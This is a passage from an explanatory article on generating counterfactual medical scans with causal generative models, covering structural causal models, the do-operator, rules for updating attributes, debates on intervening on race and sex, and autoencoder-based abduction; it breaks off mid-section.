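# Counterfactual Medical Images from Causal Generative Models

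## What a counterfactual scan is and why none can be collected

A counterfactual medical image is a synthetic version of a real patient's scan that shows how it would have looked if one thing had been different, such as if the patient had not had the disease, had been ten years older, or had been scanned on another machine. Anything that change would not have affected stays the same. Researchers make these images by combining a causal model, which sets out which features of a patient and an examination influence which others, with a generative model, a neural network that learns from ordinary scans to produce new ones. The main uses so far are testing whether diagnostic software relies on misleading cues and filling gaps in its training data. The logic comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation in the 1990s. Researchers began applying it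 to medical scans with deep generative models in about 2020.

*Pneumothorax Ex Vacuo* (Ito, 2026) describes an 84-year-old woman whose chest X-ray showed a right-sided pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. How would the same X-ray look without the effusion?

An X-ray taken after doctors drain an effusion does not show how the patient would have looked if she had never had one. Her doctors drained some of the fluid with a needle, stopping after 900 millilitres because her chest hurt, and the new X-ray differed from the old one in much more than the amount of fluid. There was now air in the space around the lung, the right half of the chest had shrunk, and the bronchus (the main airway into the lung) had shifted towards the drained side. A tumour was blocking that airway, so the lung could not expand to fill the space the fluid had left. She also stood for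 the first X-ray, with the beam passing from back to front, and sat for the second, with the beam passing from front to back.

Drainage can also add a new abnormality to the X-ray. *Pulmonary edema* (Dias, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) shows the X-rays of a 57-year-old man before and after doctors drained three litres of fluid from the right side of his chest. Two hours after the drainage, his right lung had extensive oedema (fluid in the lung tissue itself), which cleared within five days.

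Even a change of position alters how the fluid looks. It sinks to the base of the lung in a standing patient and blunts the sharp angle between ribs and diaphragm, but in a patient lying face up it spreads out behind the lung and appears as a faint veil, as *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* explains. This difference can affect diagnosis. The meta-analysis *Advancement in pleura effusion diagnosis* pooled 15 studies with 955 patients and found that chest X-rays detected about 68% of effusions, with a significant difference between positions.

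Scans taken years apart make even worse pairs. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the general difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment on one patient is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. Measuring the same patient before and after treatment solves the problem only under two assumptions. The outcome without treatment must not depend on when it is measured (temporal stability), and neither going without treatment at first nor being measured then may affect the second measurement (causal transience). Both assumptions hold well enough for Holland's example of a light switch, but they fail for two brain scans taken five years apart. The brain has aged, the patient may have started a new drug, the hospital may have bought a new scanner, and the head lies at another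 angle. Any of these can alter the same pixels as the disease.

Some counterfactual scans can be approximated more closely than others. If the question is about the scanner, the same patient can be scanned in two machines on one afternoon. Neither assumption is then badly wrong, though the patient won't lie or breathe in exactly the same way twice. If the question is about age, *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker, 2020) suggests using a second MRI from a few years later as an approximate counterfactual, provided that the paper's causal model of the brain is correct. The passage of time is then the change under study, but the second scan also reflects everything else that happened to the patient in those years, which was not part of the question.

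### Structural causal models and the do-operator

If nobody can collect the missing scan, one can still try to compute it, given an explicit account of how the real scan came about. A structural causal model is such an account. In the notation of De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, it is a set of variables, each with its own equation:

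xₖ := fₖ(paₖ, uₖ)

Here paₖ stands for the parents of xₖ, the variables in the model that cause it directly. The exogenous noise uₖ covers everything else that shapes xₖ, and the function fₖ is the mechanism. The sign := means that the right side determines xₖ, and that changing xₖ does not change its causes. For the scan, the equation is x := f(pa, u). The parents are typically age, sex, disease and the examination settings. The noise u covers what is particular to this patient on this day, such as the shape of the ribs, the depth of the breath and the detector noise.

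The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it causes, and it must contain no loops. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph for chest X-rays. Age affects effusion. Effusion affects the view, because patients with a severe effusion are less mobile, so radiographers more often image them lying down. Age, sex, effusion and view all affect the image.

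A model is Markovian if its noise terms are independent of one another. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into one factor per mechanism,

P(x₁, …, x_K) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(x_K | pa_K),

and one can learn each factor separately from data. The condition is demanding, because it rules out any unrecorded common cause. Heart failure, for instance, can produce both a pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, two signs that Dias and colleagues list together. If the chest X-ray model leaves heart failure out, then the noise behind the effusion and the noise behind the image both contain it, and they are no longer independent. A network that learns from such data may come to treat the large heart as an effect of the effusion, and shrink the heart whenever a user removes the fluid.

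The do-operator stands for an intervention. Writing do(effusion = 0) replaces the equation for effusion with the constant 0 and leaves every other equation alone. Age then no longer influences effusion, but effusion still influences the view and the image. Selecting patients who happen to have no effusion is different. If effusions are more common in old age, those patients are younger on average, and their X-rays look younger too. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of modelling an action by rewriting an equation to econometricians of the 1940s.

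Researchers disagree about whether the do operator makes sense for every variable. Holland restricts causes to conditions that a person could in principle have been exposed to or not, which includes a student's schooling but excludes their race or gender. By that standard, do(sex = male) has no causal meaning when applied to a woman's X-ray. Xing and colleagues treat do(age) and do(sex) as questions about appearance rather than as clinical actions. That seems reasonable for checking whether a diagnostic model treats the original and counterfactual images differently, but it would not justify a claim about how being male would have affected the woman's lungs.

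### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes as seeing, doing and imagining. The first is association, P(y | x), such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)), such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. The third is the counterfactual, such as whether a headache that went after I took aspirin would have gone without it. Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but being able to answer those is not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

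A small invented model makes the difference concrete. Let v be the volume, in millilitres, of the brain's ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at its centre, and let

v = 10 + 0.4 × age + 8 × disease + u,

where disease is 1 or 0 and u averages zero whatever a person's age and health. The average age is 60 in the whole population and 58 among the healthy, because the disease is commoner in older people.

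People without the disease are 58 years old on average, so the association between disease and v gives them an average v of 10 + 0.4 × 58 = 33.2 millilitres. Under do(disease = 0), nobody has the disease, so the average age is 60 and the average v is 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34. The two averages differ by 0.8 only because healthy people are, on average, two years younger than the whole population. Comparing sick people with healthy people gives a larger error. If one person in five has the disease, the sick must have an average age of 68 and an average v of 45.2, which is 12 millilitres more than the healthy average. The disease causes 8 of those millilitres, and the age difference causes the other 4.

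Both averages describe a population, but we can also ask about a single patient. If a 70-year-old patient has the disease and a v of 50, what would v have been without the disease? Pearl's procedure for answering such questions has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the observation. For a 70-year-old with the disease the equation gives 10 + 28 + 8 = 46 before noise, so u = 50 − 46 = 4.
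2. Action: apply do(disease = 0), which replaces whatever normally determines disease with the value 0.
3. Prediction: recompute v with the same noise. The result is 10 + 28 + 0 + 4 = 42.

The average ventricular volume for 70-year-olds under do(disease = 0) is 38 millilitres. This patient's counterfactual volume is 42 millilitres because their ventricles were 4 millilitres larger than age and disease could explain, and abduction preserves that difference.

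Counterfactual scans are harder to compute than the volume in this example. There, the disease adds the same 8 millilitres to everyone, so we could skip abduction and subtract 8 from 50. Holland calls this the assumption of constant effect. The effect of an effusion on an X-ray is not even roughly constant, because the lung behind the fluid looks different in every patient. Also, only one value of u fits the patient in the example, but many different lower lungs could lie behind the same white shadow on an X-ray. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over u rather than a single value, and prediction gives a range of possible scans.

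Experiments cannot replace this method, but they do settle questions about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example, also invented, in which doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if nobody did, because the drug harms people without the resistance. A randomised trial would show that the drug lowers survival overall.

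In this population, about 2% of the patients who did not take the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues can compute that figure because they wrote the equations themselves. No experiment could produce it, because no one can revive the dead patients and give them the drug.

A bigger trial would not help either. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out that a figure of this kind depends on how one person's two possible outcomes are related, and a trial reveals only one outcome per person. They repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As an intervention, guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference to your chances. But given how this particular coin fell, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels normally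 differ in this way. A patient's missing scan belongs to the counterfactual level, so data from interventions generally cannot determine it.

### New scans and altered scans

The do-operator can produce two kinds of synthetic image. Interventional data are new scans of no particular person, drawn from the population as it would be under the intervention. Counterfactual data are altered versions of real patients' scans. Pawlowski and colleagues distinguish the two by their noise, which is sampled anew from its overall distribution for an intervention but kept from the observed case for a counterfactual.

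Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) compare the two procedures in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*. To sample a new image, they set or draw the value of one variable, then draw values for the others that are consistent with it. They also draw a random code for the rest of the image's content, and a decoder network turns the values and the code into a picture. To make a counterfactual, they start from a real image and use an encoder network to extract its code. They then set the chosen variable and work out what follows for the others, and the decoder produces a picture from the new values and the original code. In the ventricle example, sampling 70-year-olds under do(disease = 0) gives a spread of volumes around 38, while altering the one patient gives 42.

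Newly sampled scans can make up for a shortage of, say, young patients with effusions in a training set, but they cannot show how an effusion changed one woman's X-ray. A new sample differs from hers in the ribs, the heart and everything else that u contains.

Papers use "interventional" and "counterfactual" in different ways. Wang and colleagues reserve "interventional" for questions about a whole population, asked without regard to what actually happened to anyone. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) uses "interventional counterfactuals" for altered versions of given images, as distinct from "backtracking" methods, which look for earlier changes that would have led to the desired attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues note that in medical imaging "counterfactual" often covers any edit that keeps the patient recognisable, such as painting a lesion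 into a scan, even without a causal model. They call such edits image counterfactuals and keep "causal counterfactual" for the output of abduction, action and prediction. From here on, "counterfactual scan" means the causal kind.

### From equations to images

A researcher can write an equation for ventricle volume by hand, but not one that turns age, sex, disease and noise into every pixel of a scan. Generative models can learn to produce the pixels instead. A generative model is a neural network that turns random numbers into images resembling those in its training data. A conditional one also takes attributes, so a user can request the brain of a 70-year-old. However realistic their output, such models by themselves stay at the level of association, because they reproduce whatever went together in the training scans. Some earlier work had combined generative networks with causal graphs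 and could simulate interventions, but it lacked a practical way to do abduction. The closest earlier method that Pawlowski and colleagues found drew fresh noise for the attributes affected by the change. Their 2020 model was the first to handle all three steps for images, using networks as mechanisms and an encoder to infer the noise of a given scan.

They first tried it on handwritten digits, where they had set the rule that thicker strokes are brighter. Because they knew this process, they could compute the true counterfactual of each digit and measure each model's error against it. When they made the strokes thicker by a fixed amount, their full model had an average pixel error of 17.6. A model that left out the effect of thickness on brightness had an error of 31.8, and one whose images depended on neither thickness nor brightness had an error of 41.6. In this case, which was simple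 enough to check, a wrong causal graph made the images less accurate.

They then used brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British population study, with age, sex, brain volume and ventricle volume as the variables. Raising a person's age made the ventricles slightly larger and the brain smaller. Changing brain volume directly had the opposite effect on the ventricles, and changing ventricle volume altered mostly the area around them. The folds of the cortex, which differ from person to person, stayed in place. These are the changes one would hope for, but here there were no true counterfactuals to compare them with. The authors could therefore judge the results only as plausible, and they stress that any conclusion depends on the causal model they assumed.

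## Which variables may change when one is set

A counterfactual scan changes one attribute and holds everything else fixed, but "everything else" can mean every other recorded attribute or only those the change would not affect. The 70-year-old in the ventricle example has the disease and a ventricular volume of 50 millilitres. Removing the disease leaves the volume at 50 if every other attribute is held fixed. If only the unaffected attributes are held fixed, the volume falls to 42, because the disease enlarges the ventricles.

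The problem is easier to see in faces. Melistas and colleagues compare portraits edited with and without a causal graph in which sex affects beards and age affects baldness. Without the graph, changing a bearded man's sex produces a woman with a beard, and making a bald man young leaves him bald.

When a variable is set, abduction, action and prediction let its effects change. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that an intervention in a causal model can alter only the descendants of the variable being set, which are its effects, the effects of those effects, and so on. Removing a patient's disease therefore cannot make the patient younger, even though healthy people are younger on average.

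### Three rules for the other attributes

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the attributes that a generator receives. Let a be the attribute that the user sets to α, and let b, c and d be the others. A prime marks a value after the change, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The deterministic rule freezes all the other attributes:

p(a′, b′, c′, d′) = 1{a′ = α} × 1{b′ = b} × 1{c′ = c} × 1{d′ = d}

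The undirected rule draws them again from whatever values tend to accompany α in the data:

p(a′, b′, c′, d′) = 1{a′ = α} × p(b′, c′, d′ | a = α)

The causal rule sets a′ = α and then treats each other attribute v according to its place in the graph:

v′ = v if v is not a descendant of a, and v′ = fᵥ(pa′ᵥ, uᵥ) if it is.

The encoder extracts the same code from the patient's image under all three rules. The rules differ only in the attributes that the decoder receives with that code.

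For the patient with the enlarged ventricles, the deterministic and causal rules both give an age of 70, but the deterministic rule gives a volume of 50 and the causal rule gives 42. The undirected rule draws both values from the healthy population, where the average age is 58 and the average volume is 33.2, so removing the disease also makes the patient about 12 years younger on average.

Ordinary conditional generators usually follow the deterministic rule, because the user must supply a value for every attribute. Generators that take text prompts can come closer to the undirected rule. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) edits chest X-rays with a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. To make a patient older, the user changes the age in the prompt and leaves out the disease, and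 the model fills in the rest from the new age and the image. The paper likens this to an intervention in a structural causal model. But the prompt doesn't specify which attributes cause which, so a user who changed the disease and left out the age might well get a patient of a different age.

### A test on digits with known causes

Ibrahim and colleagues, like Pawlowski and colleagues, began with handwritten digits whose causes they could set themselves. They used a coloured version of the Morpho-MNIST dataset, in which each image had five attributes: the digit, its thickness, its brightness, and the colours of the foreground and the background. They drew up four causal graphs over these attributes, generated a dataset from each, and trained one model per rule on each dataset, making twelve models in all. To test a model, they set one attribute, measured the others in the output image, and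 calculated the log-likelihood of those measurements under the true graph. A less negative score is better.

In one graph the digit influenced both colours. When the authors changed the digit, the deterministic rule left the old foreground colour in place, and that colour scored −2.56. The foreground colour scored −1.52 under the undirected rule and −1.51 under the causal rule. When the authors changed the foreground colour, the background should have stayed the same. It scored −1.15 under the deterministic rule and −1.14 under the causal rule, but −2.12 under the undirected rule. The new foreground colour was more common with other digits, so the undirected model changed the background to one that went with those digits.

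In another graph, thickness affected brightness, which affected foreground colour, so setting the brightness should change the colour but not the thickness. The deterministic model did better than the undirected model on thickness (−2.19 against −5.25) but worse on colour (−5.93 against −3.91). On all four graphs, the causal model was either the best or not significantly worse than the best.

Much of this follows from the definitions. Holding the other attributes fixed is correct if the attribute being set doesn't cause any of them. Resampling them conditional on the new value gives the right distribution if none of them causes the attribute being set. In the chain, brightness has both a cause and an effect among the other attributes, so neither method works.

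However, the experiment tests only part of what a counterfactual requires. Its score depends on whether a colour is probable for the new digit, not on whether this particular image would have had that colour. In the ventricle example, such a score would be higher for 38 millilitres, the average for a healthy 70-year-old, than for the correct answer of 42.

### The same rules on chest X-rays

The authors then used CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with a graph in which age affects pleural effusion and both affect lung volume. Fluid compresses the lung, and lung volume also falls with age. The arrow from age to effusion is less certain. Patients with an effusion were 63.1 years old on average, compared with 58.7 for those without, and there is some clinical evidence for a causal link. The authors acknowledge that this does not prove causation, but they assume the link is causal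 for the experiment.

The authors check that a cause has stayed fixed by using a separate network to estimate it from the new X-ray, then comparing the estimate with the original value. Checking that an effect has changed correctly is harder, because nobody knows whether a given patient would have had an effusion at 85, so they devised a proxy for this check.

1. Train a predictor to guess age from effusion alone, without the image.
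2. Set a new age and generate the counterfactual X-ray.
3. Use another network to estimate the probability of an effusion from that X-ray.
4. Feed this probability to the age predictor, and measure how far its guess is from the age that the user set.

If a model changes a young patient's age to 85 but leaves the signs of effusion unchanged, the predictor will still estimate a lower age, and the error will be large.

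The table gives the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found. Lower is better throughout.

| Attribute set | What they checked | Deterministic | Undirected | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Age stays fixed (error in years) | 3.5 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| Lung volume | Age stays fixed (error in years) | 3.7 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Lung volume | Effusion stays fixed (share that flipped) | 32% | 56% | 31% |
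| Age | Effusion follows (proxy error in years) | 23.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Age | Lung volume follows (proxy error in years) | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

The estimated age was about three years off even when the authors set age directly, so errors of 3.5 and 3.8 years suggest that age hardly changed. Age changed considerably under the undirected rule. When the authors later retrained classifiers with such images, this rule narrowed the performance gap between age groups the least.

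The proxy results need more caution. Effusion is a weak guide to age, since patients with and without it differ in average age by little more than four years. Predicting age to within 8.3 years probably relies on finer differences in the estimated probability of effusion, which may reflect signs of age elsewhere in the image. The authors checked the proxy on the digits, where they knew the true answers. But the proxy cannot distinguish the causal rule from the undirected one when the user sets age, because age has no causes in this graph, so both rules predict the same average changes.

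The flipped effusions show a different problem, in which the decoder received the right attributes but produced the wrong image. When lung volume was changed, the causal rule kept the effusion attribute fixed, yet the effusion in the image appeared to change 31% of the time.

### What happens when the graph is wrong

The causal rule did well on the digits because its graph was correct. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained a causal model on the same data with every arrow reversed in the chain from thickness to brightness to colour. On each test, this model did about as badly as the worse of the other two rules. With the arrows reversed, setting the brightness changes the thickness, which should stay fixed, and leaves the colour unchanged, when it should change.

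The authors conclude that the deterministic or undirected rule may be preferable when the graph is uncertain. This advice helps less than it seems to, because a researcher who doesn't know which way the arrows point cannot tell which rule is safe. Freezing the other attributes is safe only if the attribute being set does not affect them, and redrawing them is safe only if they do not affect it.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025), a method for adding causal attributes to an existing text-to-image model, includes a similar test on simple drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. When the light was moved, the average error in shadow length was 0.235 with no graph, 0.104 with a wrong graph and 0.051 with the correct one. Without a graph, moving the light could also move the pendulum.

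The results on brain MRI scans were less clear. When the researchers set brain volume, the correct graph reduced the error in brain volume to 0.090, from 0.142 with no graph and 0.145 with the wrong one. But the error in ventricular volume was about 0.03 in all three cases. When they set sex, the wrong graph gave the smallest error in brain volume, 0.030, compared with 0.110 for the correct graph. The paper's case for the correct graph therefore depends partly on example images, in which changes to the brain also changed the ventricles as expected.

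### Should removing an effusion change the view?

A researcher who trusts the causal graph may still not want every downstream variable to change when one is set. In the chest X-ray graph of Xing and colleagues, age affects effusion, which affects the view. Removing the effusion from a front-to-back X-ray of a patient lying down could therefore also change the view to one taken with the patient standing, which the researcher may not want.

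Xing and colleagues gave the view a yes-or-no equation:

front-to-back view = 1{u < p(effusion)}

Here p(effusion) is the probability of a front-to-back view given the effusion status, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. In an invented example, p is 0.7 with an effusion and 0.4 without one. A patient with an effusion and a front-to-back X-ray must have a u below 0.7. If the effusion is removed, the view stays the same only if u is also below 0.4, which has a probability of 4 in 7. A patient who stood for the X-ray despite an effusion has a u of at least 0.7, and would also have stood without the effusion.

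In a test of this model on 1,500 X-rays, the view changed in 307. Each of those 307 was edited in two ways, one keeping the old view and the other also changing the view. The intended effusion status could be detected with 82.7% accuracy under both edits. The images with a new view were less realistic and harder to turn back into the originals.

These scores show that the generator can produce both versions, but which one is the right counterfactual depends on what the user wants to know. The user may want to know how the patient's X-ray would have looked that day without the fluid. In that case, if she was lying down because of the fluid, the view should change. If the user instead wants to see what the fluid hides, the view should stay fixed, because changing it would alter much of the rest of the picture.

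Keeping the view fixed is also a causal query, with two interventions, do(effusion = 0) and do(view = front-to-back). *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives an example of the same approach from university admissions. To isolate the direct effect of an applicant's sex, one imagines making everyone apply to the mathematics department and compares the results of setting sex to male and to female. Similarly, the deterministic rule amounts to intervening on every attribute at once, which is wrong only when the user meant to intervene on one.

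Sometimes the user wants to keep the other variables fixed. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) test whether software that detects effusions is sensitive to a patient's age or sex. They make 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, and keep race, lung volume and effusion fixed. If effusion could change with age, a change in the software's output might be correct, and the test could not separate a correct response from a bias.

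The arrow from effusion to view is also open to doubt. Xing and colleagues drew it by hand rather than learning it from data. Severe heart failure may both cause an effusion and confine a patient to bed. Removing the fluid would not get that patient out of bed, so the view should stay the same whichever question the user is asking.

### Setting age, sex and race

We can at least imagine a treatment that prevents an effusion, but nobody can make a patient ten years older on the day of the scan, or give the patient a different sex or race while leaving the rest of their life as it was. Pearl, unlike Holland, still counts such attributes as causes. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) quotes his claim that variables nobody can manipulate are "equally eligible to receive the do(x) operator".

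Other researchers replace the attribute with something that people can change. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes proposals to replace race with factors such as education and income, or with the signals by which others recognise race. For example, an employer may respond to the name on a job application, which an experimenter can change. The nearest equivalent in an X-ray is the visible trace the attribute leaves. This fits Xing and colleagues' reading of do(age) and do(sex) as questions about appearance.

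Even as a question about appearance, do(age) is ambiguous. A patient scanned at 70 could have been 80 because she was born ten years earlier or because the scan took place ten years later. In the first case she might have smoked more or done heavier work, and in the second the hospital might have had a newer scanner. *Causal Diagrams* mentions a similar dispute over studies that try to separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort. If a generator is trained on scans taken over a few years, the older and younger patients were born decades apart, so the effect of age it learns includes differences between generations.

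Race is harder still, though researchers do set it. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), for example, treats sex, race, age and disease as causes of a chest X-ray and intervenes on race in the same way as the others. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, define self-reported race as a social, political and legal construct, and describe do(race) as a purely computational manipulation. They want to find out whether diagnostic software would produce a different result if the patient's race were different and everything else were identical.

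Their method makes "everything else" hard to define. They write the image as x = g(a, z), where a is race and z is a code for the rest of the image, and they train the code to contain as little information about race as possible. Features of the training images that help predict recorded race therefore tend to be left out of z and to change when race does. If Black and white patients had mostly attended different hospitals, traces of the hospitals' scanners could change too. They note that software can recognise race in medical images, but that it remains unclear how. Until that is known, it is difficult to say what do(race) should change in an X-ray.

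Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a more basic objection to the assumption of modularity in causal graphs, which is that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could alter without altering the rest. A graph with an arrow from sex to the choice of university department therefore assumes that sex is a trait of the individual, separate from the social patterns it is supposed to cause. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society. If they are right, one cannot change sex as a separate trait while holding those patterns fixed.

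This objection concerns sex as a social status, so it applies less to the anatomy that accounts for much of the difference between male and female chest X-rays, such as breast tissue and the size of the rib cage. It is more serious for race, which Ma and colleagues themselves define as a social construct. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that one must specify what a social category is before talking about its causal effect.

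Some philosophers think causal models can survive the objection. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, treat race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. An object can't change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, yet it still makes sense to say that a bird pecked at it because it was red. Similarly, changing race means changing some of the features that make it up, and the researcher has to state which ones. Mossé and colleagues accept that this choice is partly a moral judgement about what counts as discrimination.

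Another response is to give up interventions. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) keeps every causal law in place and considers what must have been different earlier for the attribute to have had another value. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies this approach, which avoids assuming modularity, to social categories. The drawback for medical images is that a patient's background may change along with the attribute. For example, a patient without an effusion might well be younger, which is the side effect that the causal rule is meant to prevent.

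*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) keeps interventions but drops the requirement to hold everything else equal. It defines the effect of race as the difference in how a decision-maker would respond to two people of different races, so nobody's race has to change. The two people can match in every other respect or differ in the ways their groups typically differ, and both comparisons are causal. The choice between them can change a finding. In a campaign experiment that Leavitt reanalysed, Hispanic voters preferred a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were the same.

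Diagnostic software that reads X-rays can be tested in the same two ways as a decision-maker who judges people. One test changes race while keeping everything else equal, including disease and lung volume, and the other lets disease and lung volume change with race. Software could pass one test and fail the other, so a result for do(race) means little unless the researchers state which attributes they allowed to change.

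## How generative models infer and reuse what is particular to a patient

The causal graph determines which attributes change. The image mechanism then produces the new scan from the new values of the parents and the noise inferred from the original scan. In the ventricle example, one subtraction was enough to find the noise. Finding it is harder for an image, because even a small chest X-ray of 192 by 192 pixels has 36,864 brightness values, and the neural network that produces them usually has no simple inverse.

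Pawlowski and colleagues point out that if the noise terms are independent (the Markovian assumption), one can infer each variable's noise from that variable and its parents alone. Abduction for the image therefore needs only the scan and the recorded values of all its parents. If one of those values is missing, such as the patient's age, someone has to fill it in first.

For single numbers such as brain volume, Pawlowski and colleagues used normalising flows, networks built entirely from invertible steps. Running one backwards gives the noise exactly. They did not use these networks for images because every step would have to handle as many numbers as the image has pixels, which takes a lot of computing power.

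### Variational autoencoders

The image model is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code z, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. The encoder gives a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training keeps these distributions close to a fixed bell curve, the prior p(z). In the causal version, the encoder and decoder also receive the image's parents in the causal graph.

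The model splits the image's noise u into two parts. The code z covers the larger structures, such as the shape of the ribs, and the pixel noise e covers whatever the decoder cannot predict. For each pixel, the decoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the image is

x = μ(z, pa) + σ(z, pa) × e.

Computing the exact probability of a scan would mean averaging over every possible code, which is not feasible. Training instead maximises a lower bound on it:

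log p(x | pa) ≥ E[log p(x | z, pa)] − KL[q(z | x, pa) ‖ p(z)]

Here q is the encoder's distribution, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can rebuild the scan. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior.

A trained model produces a counterfactual scan in three steps.

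1. Abduction: draw z from the encoder, then compute e = (x − μ(z, pa)) / σ(z, pa).
2. Action: replace the parents pa with their new values pa′.
3. Prediction: compute x′ = μ(z, pa′) + σ(z, pa′) × e.

Here is the calculation for one pixel, with invented numbers. The pixel lies at the base of the right lung in a patient with an effusion, and its brightness is 182 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Given the patient's code and an effusion, the decoder predicts a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 8, so e = (182 − 170) / 8 = 1.5. Given the same code and no effusion, it predicts a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 6. The counterfactual pixel's brightness is therefore 90 + 6 × 1.5 = 99.

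An ordinary conditional generator could output the mean for this pixel, 90, but doing this for every pixel tends to blur the image. It could instead draw new pixel noise, but then the image's grain would be unrelated to the original scan's.

In their experiments, Pawlowski and colleagues kept the standard deviation constant, which simplifies the formula to

x′ = x + [μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa)].

The model thus adds the difference between two decoder outputs to the original scan. With the standard deviation fixed at 8, the example pixel becomes 182 + (90 − 170) = 102. If the parents stay the same, the difference is zero and the model returns the original scan exactly, however poor the decoder is.

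However, the decoder's mistakes also end up in e and reappear in the counterfactual. If the decoder had underestimated the brightness of the fluid and predicted 150 instead of 170, the new pixel would be 182 + (90 − 150) = 122, and a trace of the effusion would remain. Each pixel's noise also stays at that pixel's position, so if removing the fluid changes the outline of the diaphragm, any part of the old edge that the decoder missed stays where it was.

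De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the 2020 model used small networks, low-resolution images and a standard deviation close to zero. In their view, it behaved much like an invertible flow, which partly explains why its random samples were poor even though its counterfactuals were convincing.

### Hierarchical autoencoders

To get sharper images, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the single code with a stack of codes, z_L down to z₁. The top code sets the coarse layout and the lower ones add finer detail. The decoder builds the image layer by layer:

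hᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ + fᵢ(zᵢ, pa)

Each h is an array of features. The first is a learned starting point. The last, h₁, is the same size as the scan and gives the mean and standard deviation of every pixel. Abduction and prediction then work as before, but use the whole stack instead of the single code.

The best hierarchical autoencoders learn their prior from data, with the distribution of each code depending on the codes above it. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues leave the parents out of this prior and let them enter only through the functions fᵢ, because z is part of the exogenous noise, which must be independent of the parents in a Markovian model. If the prior depended on the parents, patients with and without an effusion could have different typical codes. The code could then record that there is fluid at the base of the right lung, and reusing it to generate a counterfactual without the effusion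 would keep the fluid in the image.

Even when the prior on z does not depend on the parents, the encoder can store signs of the effusion in z, and the decoder can rely on those signs instead of on the parents. The paper reports that its decoder sometimes ignored changed parents when the code came from a real image, even if it followed them when the code was random, and adds a fine-tuning stage to correct this.

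The 2023 hierarchical model clearly improved on the 2020 design in a comparison on Morpho-MNIST digits, whose true mechanisms are known. When the digit was changed, a classifier recognised the intended digit in 83.2% of the older model's images and 99.5% of the newer model's. When the thickness was changed, the average error in brightness was 8.3 for the older model and 1.8 for the newer one. The older model was slightly better at thickness itself, with an error of 0.112 against 0.125.

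The older model's weakness came partly from its settings. A heavier penalty on the code raised its accuracy on changed digits to 97.9%, but also increased the brightness error in the same test from 10.4 to 15.1.

The authors then applied the new model to brain MRI scans and chest X-rays of 192 by 192 pixels. Its standard deviations were not close to zero, so different draws of z could give different counterfactuals for the same patient. The authors mapped how much these counterfactuals varied across the image. This variation covers only the possibilities the model has learned.

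### Letting the code depend on the parents

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also built a version in which the prior depends on the parents, because several codes can explain the same scan equally well and this reduces the ambiguity. The code is then no longer noise. It becomes a latent mediator, an unmeasured variable that the parents affect and that in turn affects the image.

Changing the parents should now change the code too, so the model has to find the noise behind the code. For each layer it computes

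wᵢ = (zᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation that the encoder gives for the original scan. It then forms a new code z′ from the same w and a new mean and standard deviation. These could come from the prior for the new parents alone, but the authors found that blending it with the encoder's distribution for the original scan preserved the patient's identity better. The blend is a practical compromise. Unless the prior has zero weight in it, the code shifts even when no parent changes, and the original scan does not come back exactly.

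Because the parents now affect the image along two routes, the model can separate three effects. Let g(pa, z) be the image that the model produces from parents pa and code z:

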